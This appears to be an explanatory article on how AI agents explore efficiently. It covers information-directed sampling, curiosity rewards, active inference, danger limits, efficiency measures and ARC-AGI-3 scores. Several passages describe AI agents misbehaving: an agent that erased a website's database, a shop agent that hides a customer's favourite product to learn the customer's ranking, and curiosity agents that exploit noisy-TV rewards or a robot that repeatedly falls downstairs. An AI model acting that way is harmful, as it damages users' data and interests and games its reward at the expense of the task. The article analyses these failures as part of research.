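√(½ × |A| × H × T),

if rewards vary by no more than 1. Here |A| is the number of actions and H is the agent's initial uncertainty about which is best, in nats. The proof has three main steps.

1. At each step, the squared regret is at most |A|/2 times the information gain.
2. The agent can't gain more information in total than the H it lacks at the start, so the squared regrets add up to at most ½ × |A| × H.
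3. For a given sum of squares, the total regret is largest when it is the same at every step, which gives the formula.

With ten actions, each equally likely to be the best, the limit on regret over 1,000 steps is about 107 units. In a simulation of this kind, the rule's average regret was 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 130.7 for a standard upper-confidence-bound rule.

The formula ignores how much time is left. For the two-patch forager, staying in the known patch has a regret of 1.5 units and gains no information, while trying the second patch has a regret of 2.1 units and gains 0.88 bits. The ratio is lowest if the forager always tries the second patch, so a forager following the formula would try it even on its last day, when the trial is no longer worthwhile.

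Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, adapted the rule for agents that give later rewards less weight. They replaced g with (1 − γ)H + γg, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before and H is now the agent's current uncertainty. If γ is 0, every action gets the same credit for information, so the agent only minimises its regret. With this change, the two-patch forager never tries the second patch if it expects fewer than 1.8 days and always does if it expects more than 2.3. The best threshold is 1.4 days, so under the new rule the forager explores slightly too little.

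Information gain can also be hard to calculate. With 70 options, Russo and Van Roy's program needed 0.19 seconds per choice, thousands of times longer than Thompson sampling took. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that practical versions of the rule are rare for this reason, and sketches one in which a language model estimates each action's regret and information gain.

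A designer can include energy by subtracting the amount an action uses from its reward. Danger is harder, because Russo and Van Roy assume that no action changes what the agent can do later. If the forager died in the second patch, the formula would count the loss of that day's food but not of the food from all the days after it.

### Rewarding curiosity

In information-directed sampling, g counts only information about which action is best. Without that restriction, an agent may gather information it has no use for. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a customer will always find their favourite product if a shop shows them its whole catalogue. An agent that also values learning the customer's full ranking will hide the favourite to find out which product comes second.

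Curiosity rewards often have this problem. Programmers use them where ordinary rewards are rare, such as in a maze that pays only at the exit. The agent learns from a total reward of

r = rₑ + βrᵢ,

where rₑ comes from the task, rᵢ is the curiosity reward and β sets its weight.

A common choice for rᵢ is the error in the agent's prediction of what it will see next. As the agent learns what a new corridor looks like, the error falls and the agent moves on. But no agent can learn to predict the static on an untuned television, so the error stays high and the agent can keep earning rewards by watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

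Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress instead. Their reward is

rᵢ = (expected log error before the latest update) − (log error now).

Suppose one update reduces an agent's prediction error in a corridor from 0.4 to 0.1, while its error in front of the television stays at 1. A reward for prediction error is then 0.1 in the corridor and 1 at the television. A reward for learning progress is ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39 in the corridor and 0 at the television. The agent needs two neural networks, one to predict what it will see and another to estimate what its error would have been before the update.

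Hou and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze with 2,176 positions. When one wall showed static, or when standing still produced random photographs, their agent visited more of the maze than any other agent tested. Without such noise, another method did best. The researchers also tested agents controlling a simulated car, and measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent reached.

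| What the agent's curiosity reward measured | Reached without noise | Reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error in features the agent can influence | 91% | 13% |

The last method probably did so badly because the agent could switch the noise on, so the noise counted as something it could influence. Learning progress held up best under noise, but its lead over disagreement is uncertain because each figure comes from only five runs and the results varied widely. Without noise, four of the six rival methods did better than learning progress.

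These tests involved training, so a poor result could mean either that the reward was wrong or that the agent had not learned to maximise it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) separated these explanations in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by working out what a perfect maximiser would do.

In the main example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then turns off the machine's display. Play keeps the display running. The display shows digits and colours that are partly random, but the agent already knows the rule behind them.

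An agent that inspects learns strictly more than one that plays. It could reproduce the playing agent's records by copying the alarm readings and generating the digits and colours itself. But the playing agent can't determine the inspection result from its own records, because the alarm might still ring later however long it has been silent. In the worst case, it can do no better than guess the result by tossing a coin.

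Viteri and colleagues proved that perfect maximisers of three common rewards would all skip the inspection. The result holds for a reward for observations the agent has rarely made, whenever the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more. It also holds for rewards for surprising observations and for influence over future observations, whenever later rewards count for less. More training would only make the agent better at maximising the wrong reward.

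Rewarding information gain works better. The agent always inspects if later gains count for less. Without that discounting, every strategy eventually earns the same 2 bits, so the agent has no reason to inspect. Viteri and colleagues proved that this tie can't arise when the agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and gives each some probability. Total information gain then always ranks a strictly better explorer higher.

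How a designer measures learning can also change which option an agent prefers. Suppose an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or only three of them, one at a time. A reward for information gain gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the total change in the agent's probabilities, the first option gives 1.875 and the second gives 3, because several small changes can add up to more than one large one.

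Viteri and colleagues' standard ranks agents by how much they eventually learn, however long they take, so an agent that collects its evidence in ten steps ranks no higher than one that needs a million. None of these curiosity rewards subtracts anything for danger either, so a robot rewarded for learning progress could earn that reward by falling downstairs repeatedly until it had learned to predict the fall.

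### Preferred outcomes and open futures

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, combines preferences and information in one score. The designer writes the agent's preferences as a probability distribution p*, in which the outcomes the agent should seek are very likely. The agent then favours actions with a low expected free energy G, where

−G = E[ln p*(y)] + I.

Here y is what the agent will observe, and I is how much information it expects to gain about whatever it can't observe directly. Both terms are in nats, so the preferences determine how much the agent will give up for information.

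Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, tested this on a grid with two goals, one with a reward and one with a loss. A clue at the end of a dead-end corridor showed which was which. The agent's preferences assigned a probability of 0.998 to a reward, 0.001 to a loss and 0.001 to no result. Every step without a reward therefore scored ln 0.001, or −6.9 nats, while learning which goal had the reward gained only 0.69 nats. A loss also scored no worse than no result, so guessing looked better than waiting.

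Kouw compared the standard agent with one whose plans had to provide a minimum amount of information. The second agent multiplies I by a weight and solves for the weight that meets the minimum. The weight is 0 if the agent's preferences already lead it to learn enough, and a weight of 1 makes it the same as the standard agent. The table shows the results of 200 trials.

| Agent | Fetched the clue | Reached the right goal |
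|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 45% |
| With a minimum amount of information | 100% | 84% |
| Standard, with a stronger dislike of losses | 100% | 99.5% |

The constrained agent failed when it dithered in the corridor after reading the clue. It planned only six steps ahead, and both goals were further away. The third agent used the standard formula but did better than the standard agent because Kouw had changed its preferences to make a blind guess worse than waiting. The standard agent's failure therefore came from its preferences as well as the formula.

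The constrained agent's perfect record with the clue is also less impressive than it looks, because no plan could provide the required minimum of information. The weight on information therefore rose to its preset maximum of 1,000, and information outweighed almost everything else. When Kouw tried lower minimums, the weight settled at intermediate values, and the agent went from guessing to fetching the clue as the minimum rose.

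The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for the entropy of its present and future actions, without specifying any preferences. Some versions also reward variety in the states it visits. An agent that chooses among five actions with equal probability receives ln 5, or 1.61 nats, per step. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, this adds up to 161 nats over an unlimited future. A dead agent has no choices and receives nothing, so the agent avoids death even without a penalty for dying.

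*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the two approaches on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. An agent used one unit of energy per step, could store up to 30 and gained 15 when it found food. Food came and went at random, and an agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it had any.

The active inference agent's lifespan depended on a setting that controls how consistently it chooses the best-scoring action. At the lowest value tested, it explored widely but survived only 539 steps on average. At the highest, it survived 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of its time at one food source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then chose the value at which the active inference agent lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent.

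| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The maximum occupancy agent wandered when it had more than about half its maximum energy and headed for food when it had less. Unlike the hungry sparrows, which explored more, it already knew where the food was.

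The comparison depends partly on the penalty for death in the active inference agent. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave the agent preferences that imply a penalty of 1,382, but they used 100. With the higher penalty, the agent lived much longer and used less of the grid. With no penalty, it preferred being nearly dead to being well fed at most settings. They chose 100 because the agent then both survived and explored. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it shows that the researchers still had to choose the penalty themselves.

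The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for moving around but has no term for reducing its uncertainty about the world. In one of Viteri and colleagues' examples, an agent that follows the principle reads an unknown bit only a third of the time, even though reading it is the only way to learn how its world works.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

A penalty for death is a price, and an agent will pay any price if it expects to gain enough in return. A designer can instead set a limit. The agent then maximises its learning or reward, J(π), while keeping its expected harm, C(π), no higher than some amount d. A limit on energy takes the same form. A standard way to solve such a problem is to combine both parts in a Lagrangian:

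L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The agent looks for the policy π that maximizes L. Meanwhile, the program adjusts λ, the penalty on expected harm, until the agent stays within the limit. It raises λ when expected harm is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when expected harm is below the limit.

Suppose a robot has three ways to map a building.

| Plan | Rooms mapped | Chance of damage |
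|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 6 | 0.5% |
| Bold | 10 | 2% |

If the designer subtracts 3 rooms from a plan's score for each percentage point of danger, the moderate plan scores 4.5, the bold plan 4 and the cautious plan 3.7, so the robot chooses the moderate plan. If the map becomes twice as valuable, the bold plan scores 14 and the moderate plan 10.5, so the robot switches to the bold plan, which is four times as dangerous.

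If the designer instead sets a limit of 1%, the program settles on a λ of 2.67 rooms per percentage point, at which the moderate and bold plans score the same. The robot meets the limit exactly by choosing the bold plan one time in three. If the map becomes twice as valuable, λ doubles and the robot's behaviour doesn't change.

Animals come closer to weighing danger against benefits than to keeping it below a fixed limit. Krivan and Vrkoc's formula for foragers weights danger by the animal's own expected future offspring. A fixed limit on danger may suit machines better when they endanger other people, because their operators might otherwise decide that a valuable enough result justifies any risk.

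When the robot is comfortably within its danger limit, λ falls to zero and the robot has no reason to avoid extra danger. With a limit of 2%, it would choose the bold plan even if that plan mapped only one more room than the moderate one. A designer can avoid this by combining the limit with a fixed penalty for danger, which applies even within the limit.

Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, used a limit to decide when an agent has learned enough. Their agent investigates a problem by making queries, such as uncovering patches of a hidden image until it can tell what the image shows. It should use as few queries as possible while giving a wrong answer with probability no higher than δ. The Lagrangian is

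−E[τ] + λ[P(correct) − 1 + δ],

where τ is the number of queries. Each query costs 1 point, and when the agent stops it receives λ times its confidence in its answer. If λ is 40, one last query is worth making only if it should raise that confidence by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The researchers trained neural networks on many problems of the same kind, then gave them new ones. The trained agents did about as well as methods designed for particular problems, without needing a description of how queries and answers were related.

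This limit covers wrong answers given by an ideally trained agent. It doesn't cover training, when the agent learns by trial and error and λ is still changing. Early wrong guesses about an image do no harm, but a robot trained in a real building could do a lot of damage before λ settled. To protect the building, the designer would have to train the robot in simulation or apply the limit from its first move.

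Kouw's minimum, too, limits something other than harm. Kouw mentions earlier work by van de Laar and colleagues that comes closer to limiting harm, because it limits the probability that an outcome will violate a specified requirement.

A designer also has to decide what period a limit on danger covers. A robot that runs the same small risk of destruction on every job will almost certainly be destroyed if it never stops, like the agents in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. A limit on the total risk over its working life would prevent this, but the robot would have to stop taking risks once it had used up its allowance.

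Any limit or penalty also depends on the agent's estimate of C. Even a very strict limit would not have stopped the agent that erased the website's database, because the agent had not recognised the danger.

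## How can an observer measure how efficiently an agent explored?

An observer can count an agent's moves, measure its electricity use and list the damage it does. Any measure of efficient exploration also needs an estimate of what the agent has learned, which is harder to observe. Chollet's formula defines learning most carefully, but nobody can calculate it exactly, and the measures that researchers can calculate leave more out.

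### Chollet's formula

For each task, Chollet divides how far the learner had to go beyond its training by how much relevant information it had. He multiplies the result by the skill reached and the value of the task, then averages over many tasks.

To put numbers on these ideas, he uses the length of the shortest computer program that can do something. Let L(S) be the length in bits of the shortest program S that solves the task well enough, and let L(S | x) be the number of bits still needed to produce S by someone who already has x. The fraction has three parts:

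- Generalisation difficulty, GD = L(S | B, N) / L(S). N is the learner's starting state, and B is the shortest program that does perfectly in training. GD is therefore the share of the solution that these two leave unexplained.
- Priors, P = [L(S) − L(S | N)] / L(S). This is the share of the solution already present in the learner at the start.
- Experience, E = Σ [L(S | Nₜ) − L(S | Nₜ, dₜ)] / L(S). Nₜ is the learner's state at step t and dₜ is the data it receives then, so E adds up the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step.

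Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner is shown that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the shortest rule that fits the training points fails on the new one.

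The full score is

average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(c) × GD / (P + E)],

where θ is the required skill, ω is the value of reaching it, and p(c) is the probability of a particular course of training c. The sum covers only courses that bring the learner up to the required skill.

Suppose three learners reach the same skill on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The figures are invented.

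| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner has to encounter the same useful facts several times before it learns them, so the information it encounters, counting repeats, adds up to more than the whole solution contains. The pre-programmed learner has no more information in total than the fast one, but it scores a tenth as much because its designers left it little to learn.

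No program can calculate L(S) in every case. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. File compression gives an upper limit on L(S), but the formula uses differences and ratios of such lengths, so these upper limits don't put a limit on the score. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, and suggests that developers could optimise a computable approximation of it.

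### Adding energy and danger to the formula

One way to add the penalties Chollet suggested would be to enlarge the bottom of the fraction:

GD / (P + E + aJ + bR).

J is the energy used and R is the probability of serious harm. The weights a and b convert energy and danger into units of information, but the formula doesn't determine their values. If the fast learner in the table uses 10 megajoules and the slow one uses 1, the slow learner scores higher whenever a is more than 1/9 per megajoule.

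Whoever adds these terms must also decide which energy to count. For a language model, J could cover only the energy used during exploration, or it could also include a share of the energy used to train the model.

Death already lowers the score indirectly. A learner that dies during half its possible courses of training loses half its score, because those courses drop out of the sum. It would lose just as much if it survived them but failed to learn, so R would have to distinguish between the two cases.

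### Counting queries

If an experimenter builds the environment, it is sometimes possible to work out how few observations could reveal its rules. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, did this for 96 puzzles with hidden rules, such as ciphers, electronic circuits and moving objects. An agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs, and then has to predict the outputs for new inputs. Its efficiency is

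η = T* / T if it answers every test question correctly, and 0 otherwise,

where T* is the smallest number of queries that could be enough and T is the number it used.

Counting bits gives a lower limit on T*. A circuit with four inputs and eight gates has about 10¹² possible designs, so identifying it takes about 40 bits. Each query shows the outputs of all eight gates, which is at most 8 bits, so the agent needs at least five queries. For a cipher that always replaces a given letter with the same symbol, one query containing the whole alphabet is enough, so an agent that cracks it after ten queries scores 0.1.

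Yin and colleagues compared these minimums with the number of queries people used and with the accuracy of the best language model after ten queries.

| Hidden rule | Fewest queries that could be enough | Queries people used | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion at constant speed | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Cipher that shifts every letter equally | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| Cipher with a repeating six-letter key | 2–3 | about 3 | 15% |
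| Double pendulum | 6–8 | about 8 | 21% |
| Ten-input circuit that adds numbers | 11–14 | about 12 | 24% |

(The accuracies for ciphers and circuits seem to be averages over all the puzzles of that type and difficulty.)

People did better on some puzzles but worse on hard ones about computer code, where they answered 3% of questions correctly after ten queries, compared with 53% for the best model. For several kinds of puzzle, people attempted only two to five examples.

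The models had to use all their queries before the test began, so a model that understood a cipher after one query would still have scored 0.1. η therefore doesn't measure how soon the models could have stopped. The results are better evidence about whether ten queries were enough, and for the adding circuit, ten was below the theoretical minimum.

Another experiment tested whether three models adapted their queries to earlier answers. In one condition they received each answer right after the query, and in the other they received all the answers at the end. An agent that adapts should do better with immediate answers, but the models did about equally well either way. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models can't improve their exploration strategy as they go.

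Yin and colleagues call o4-mini inefficient for exploring an eight-input circuit by switching on one input at a time, but in their own mathematical analysis they recommend starting in almost exactly this way. The model then got every test question wrong, so it may have made mostly sensible queries but failed to draw the right conclusions from them. An observer can't tell poor exploration from poor reasoning using a score based on success and number of queries.

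The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explore better. The method also depends on T*, which assumes the agent knows what kind of rule to look for. An agent that already suspects a simple cipher can solve it in one query, while one with no idea has to test other possibilities. Unlike Chollet's formula, η counts that prior knowledge as efficiency.

### Bits per action

Counting queries gives an agent no credit for partial knowledge. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, defines a measure called Depth, which does:

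Depth = E[ΔH / a].

An observer can measure how efficiently an agent explored as ΔH/a, where ΔH is how much the agent's uncertainty fell while it explored and a is the number of exploratory actions it took. If an agent starts with eight equally likely rules and eliminates six of them in three actions, it gains 2 bits, or 0.67 bits per action.

Depth is a rate, so it doesn't show how much the agent learned in total. An agent that gains 1 bit in its only exploratory action has a higher Depth than one that gains 3 bits in four actions, although the second agent knows more. An agent can also score lower for discovering a mistake. Suppose it is 90% sure of one of two rules, and an unexpected result makes it 50% sure. Its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so its measured gain is −0.53 bits. This problem disappears if the observer averages over all the results the agent could have seen,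 but not if they score a single run.

The observer also has to find out what the agent believes. Liew's agent is a language model that describes its uncertainty in words, and the program treats a longer description as greater uncertainty. Liew calls this a weak proxy. A wordier model would seem less certain even if its actual uncertainty were the same.

An observer who knows all the possible rules could instead count how many of them each result eliminates. This count would measure the information available to the agent, though the agent may have overlooked some of it. Comparing the count with the agent's answers in a later test would help show whether the agent chose poor experiments or misunderstood the results of good ones.

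ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency ratio, and Liew explains why by combining Depth with Speed, which is the average of one divided by the total number of actions. The explanation assumes that the best available combinations of Speed and Depth form a convex curve, which Liew proves only for simple environments. It also assumes that the agent is not fast enough to reach the benchmark's upper limit on credit.

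In the simplest of these environments, one exploratory action reveals which of two rules is true. With the correct rule the agent needs 5 more actions, and with the wrong one it wastes 100. An agent that explores first takes 6 actions, while one that guesses takes 52.5 on average. Exploring is better for both Speed and Depth, so there is no trade-off between them here. Liew also predicts that small departures from the best strategy will reduce the score in proportion to their square, but the calculated loss here is proportional to the departure itself. Depth can still be a useful measure, but this argument doesn't explain the squared score.

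### Information per joule

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to process information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least

k_B T ln 2

joules of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is now the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A learner that keeps reusing the same memory therefore can't gain more than about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

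Rao (2025), in *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation*, applies this idea to an automated laboratory that repeatedly makes a measurement, updates its beliefs and erases the record. Its efficiency is

η = I / (W / k_B T),

where I is the information gained in nats and W is the work done. Each round takes at least k_B T × (I + H) of work, where H is the entropy of the record.

If a perfect measurement shows how a fair coin landed, I and H are both 1 bit, so the highest possible efficiency is 1/2. If the measurement is right only nine times in ten, the laboratory gains 0.53 bits but still has to erase a 1-bit record, so the limit falls to 0.35. Rao gives 1 as the general upper limit, but by the same formula it should be 1/2, because a measurement can't provide more information than its record contains.

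Bits per joule can also reward an agent for learning things it doesn't need. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, proposes counting only useful information:

efficiency = ΔC / W.

C is the information in the agent's internal state about future conditions that matter for its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations show. W is the work that ends up as waste heat. In Djordjevic's example, agents see two random bits, but only one determines which action is safe. The energy figures are theoretical minimums, in units of k_B T ln 2.

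| What the agent learns | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy | Stored bits per unit of energy | Useful bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bit that matters | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| The irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0.063 | 0 |

The agent that memorises everything looks the most efficient if the observer counts all stored bits, but the agent that learned only what mattered ranks highest if the observer counts only useful bits. However, the experimenter decided in advance which bit was useful, and Djordjevic accepts that measuring usefulness in realistic settings is an unsolved problem.

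Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power by its weighted performance on a set of tasks, so a lower figure is better. Perrier also derives a theoretical minimum for this ratio by assuming that intelligence can't exceed some constant multiple of the number of irreversible operations a system performs. Nobody has measured that constant, and Perrier leaves experimental tests to later work.

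Dividing by watts can also favour slow machines. A machine that draws 10 watts for 100 hours looks ten times as efficient as one that draws 100 watts for an hour and performs equally well, although the slower machine uses ten times as much energy.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 language models small enough to run on personal computers, using about a million questions and several kinds of chip. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold, while accuracy per joule improved 18-fold because the newer chips also finished sooner. The software power readings can be off by 10–15%, which is small compared with these improvements. However, the study measured how efficiently models answer questions, not how efficiently they explore.

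*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) calculates learning per joule by comparing two language models trained on the same text. The larger model can compress new text better, saving about 0.45 bits per token (a word or part of a word), or 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more than training the smaller model, so the extra learning came to about 0.1 bits per joule.

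That is more than 10²¹ times below Landauer's limit, so the limit has no practical use for comparing today's systems. The figure of 0.1 also depends on the choice of a billion tokens. With ten billion, the same two models would give 1 bit per joule. Comparing either figure with the rough estimate of 10 millijoules per bit for a fruit fly's memory would be misleading, because the calculations count different kinds of bits.

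Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting which energy the ratio includes, how long the test lasted and how the researchers estimated the information. They also show that the ratio has no upper limit if an agent receives blank memory and nobody counts the energy used to prepare it.

An observer could apply this advice to exploration. Suppose an agent finds out which of eight rules governs an environment while its computer draws 300 watts for 20 seconds. The agent has gained 3 bits using 6,000 joules, or 0.0005 bits per joule. If the computer would have drawn 100 watts while idle, exploring added only 4,000 joules, which gives 0.00075 bits per joule. The observer could use either measure to compare agents, provided the same one is used for all.

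Of these energy measures, accuracy per joule and bits of compression per joule already give practical numbers, but neither measures exploration. Rao's and Perrier's formulas have so far produced only theoretical limits, and Djordjevic's only a worked example.

### Measuring danger

An observer could divide the number of deaths by the amount learned, but must include the runs in which the agent died. Suppose an agent explores ten times. In one run it dies immediately, learning nothing, and in each of the other nine it gains 3 bits, so it dies once per 27 bits learned. An observer who averaged only the completed runs would report 3 bits per run and no deaths.

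A reasonably careful agent also rarely dies, so measuring its risk of death takes many runs. If an agent survives 100 runs, its true risk could still be as high as about 3% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a death, which is practical in a simulator but not with expensive robots.

Constraint violations, such as driving too fast or opening a forbidden file, usually happen more often than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. But a simple count gives a minor violation the same weight as a disastrous one, and it omits dangers that nobody thought to forbid. The agent that erased a website's database had permission to run commands there, so an observer counting only forbidden actions might have recorded no violation.

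Irreversible changes are closer to what makes exploration dangerous. For software, an observer can save a copy of the system beforehand, let the agent explore and then check which changes would be impossible to undo without that copy. The observer still has to judge how much each loss matters, since using a drop of a common chemical is as irreversible as destroying the only sample of a rare one.

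An operator can restart a software agent but may be unable to restore other people's data, so an observer should record harm to the agent separately from harm to others.

An agent that faces less danger per bit can still face more danger in total if it gains more bits. For example, an agent that runs a 0.05% risk for each bit and gains 100 bits has a total risk of about 5%, while one that runs a 0.1% risk for each bit and gains only 3 has a total risk of about 0.3%. Someone deciding whether to let an agent into a building needs to know the total risk as well as the rate.

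Adaptive reach, Djordjevic's measure of capability, is the probability that a system survives or achieves its goal, averaged over many environments. If the observer defines success as survival, adaptive reach measures safety directly. But it doesn't measure how much the agent learned, and an agent that stays where it is might score well.

### One score or three figures?

Suppose three robots explore the same building, with these invented results.

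| Robot | Information gained per run | Energy used per run | Runs ending in serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 bits | 4 kilojoules | 1 in 1,000 |
| B | 6 bits | 2 kilojoules | 8 in 1,000 |
| C | 5 bits | 4 kilojoules | 8 in 1,000 |

An observer could combine these figures into one score by subtracting half a point for each kilojoule and b points for each damaging run per 1,000. If b is 0.25, robot A scores 3.75 and robot B scores 3. If b is 0.1, A scores 3.9 and B scores 4.2. A scores higher than B whenever b is more than 1/7.

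Readers who see only the scores can't tell that the order of A and B depends on this choice. With the separate figures, they can apply their own weights. A hospital would probably choose A, while the owner of an empty warehouse might prefer B. Readers can reject C without weights, because it learns less than A and B and isn't better than either on energy or danger.

A single score is sometimes necessary to pick the winner of a contest or to tell an agent in training which of two results is better. But a higher score may hide greater danger if the agent also saved enough energy.

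Several researchers who propose efficiency measures prefer to report separate figures. Djordjevic wants a profile that shows capability, useful knowledge and learning efficiency. Takahashi and Hayashi report both how much an agent learns per joule and how much it can influence its future observations per joule.

Separate figures are easier to compare if every agent reaches the same level of skill, as Chollet recommends for comparisons of intelligence. Otherwise an agent can save energy and avoid danger by stopping early. If a contest needs a ranking, its organisers could require a minimum amount of knowledge, set a limit on danger, and rank the qualifying agents by how much energy they used. The organisers would still have to choose both thresholds, but everyone could see them.

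## What has ARC-AGI-3 shown, and does counting actions capture energy and danger?

ARC-AGI-3 ranks agents by a single score that depends on how many moves they make. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. By November, one had scored 100%. AI agents can now work out small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. This doesn't show that they use little energy or would avoid danger, because the score measures neither directly.

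### The games

Each game is a puzzle on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so the player can think for as long as it likes. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

In one game, the player has to carry a symbol across a map, changing it on the way until it matches its target. In another, the player adjusts the volumes of several objects until they reach the right heights. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and goals. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the player how the game works. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

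ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. The Foundation tests commercial models on one private set and contest entries on the other.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

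### How moves become a score

To set the human baseline for a level, the Foundation ranks the testers who completed it by how many moves they made and takes the middle one. (With an even number, it takes the less efficient of the middle two.) If that person made h moves and the agent makes a moves, the agent's score for the level is

(h/a)².

The core of RHAE, or Relative Human Action Efficiency, is the person's number of moves divided by the agent's, squared. If the person made 10 moves and the agent makes 100, the agent scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises waste more heavily, so an agent that makes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, not 50%. To limit its own costs, the Foundation stops commercial models once they have made five times the human number of moves. In its tests, the agent that needs 100 moves would have to stop after 50 and would score nothing.

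Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels, makes twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15 ≈ 47%.

An agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level and so make up for a lower score on another. (*ARC-AGI-3* gives this maximum in its text, but its printed formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%.) The score for a whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so scores above 100% can't make up for an unfinished level. But an agent that scored 115% on the first four levels could take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100% for the game.

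OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scores 48%. The average is presumably this low because the baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, while a tester who gives up scores nothing for the remaining levels.

The Foundation counts only moves that affect the game, so reasoning and calculation don't add to the count. It chose this measure partly because people and machines make the same moves, so their results are easy to compare, and partly because it penalises blind trial and error. The Foundation also treats the count as a stand-in for data, time, computation and risk.

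### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what earlier information the model can use. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

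The table adds later results from ARC Prize's list and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the Foundation released on 4 December.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
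| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from the same harness. Many people instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%. The fair comparison still shows a very large improvement in two months.

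Some models that do well on static puzzles do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's earlier test, where the solver infers a rule from given examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from given examples seems to be a different skill from finding the evidence oneself, though poor memory between moves might also explain some of the gap.

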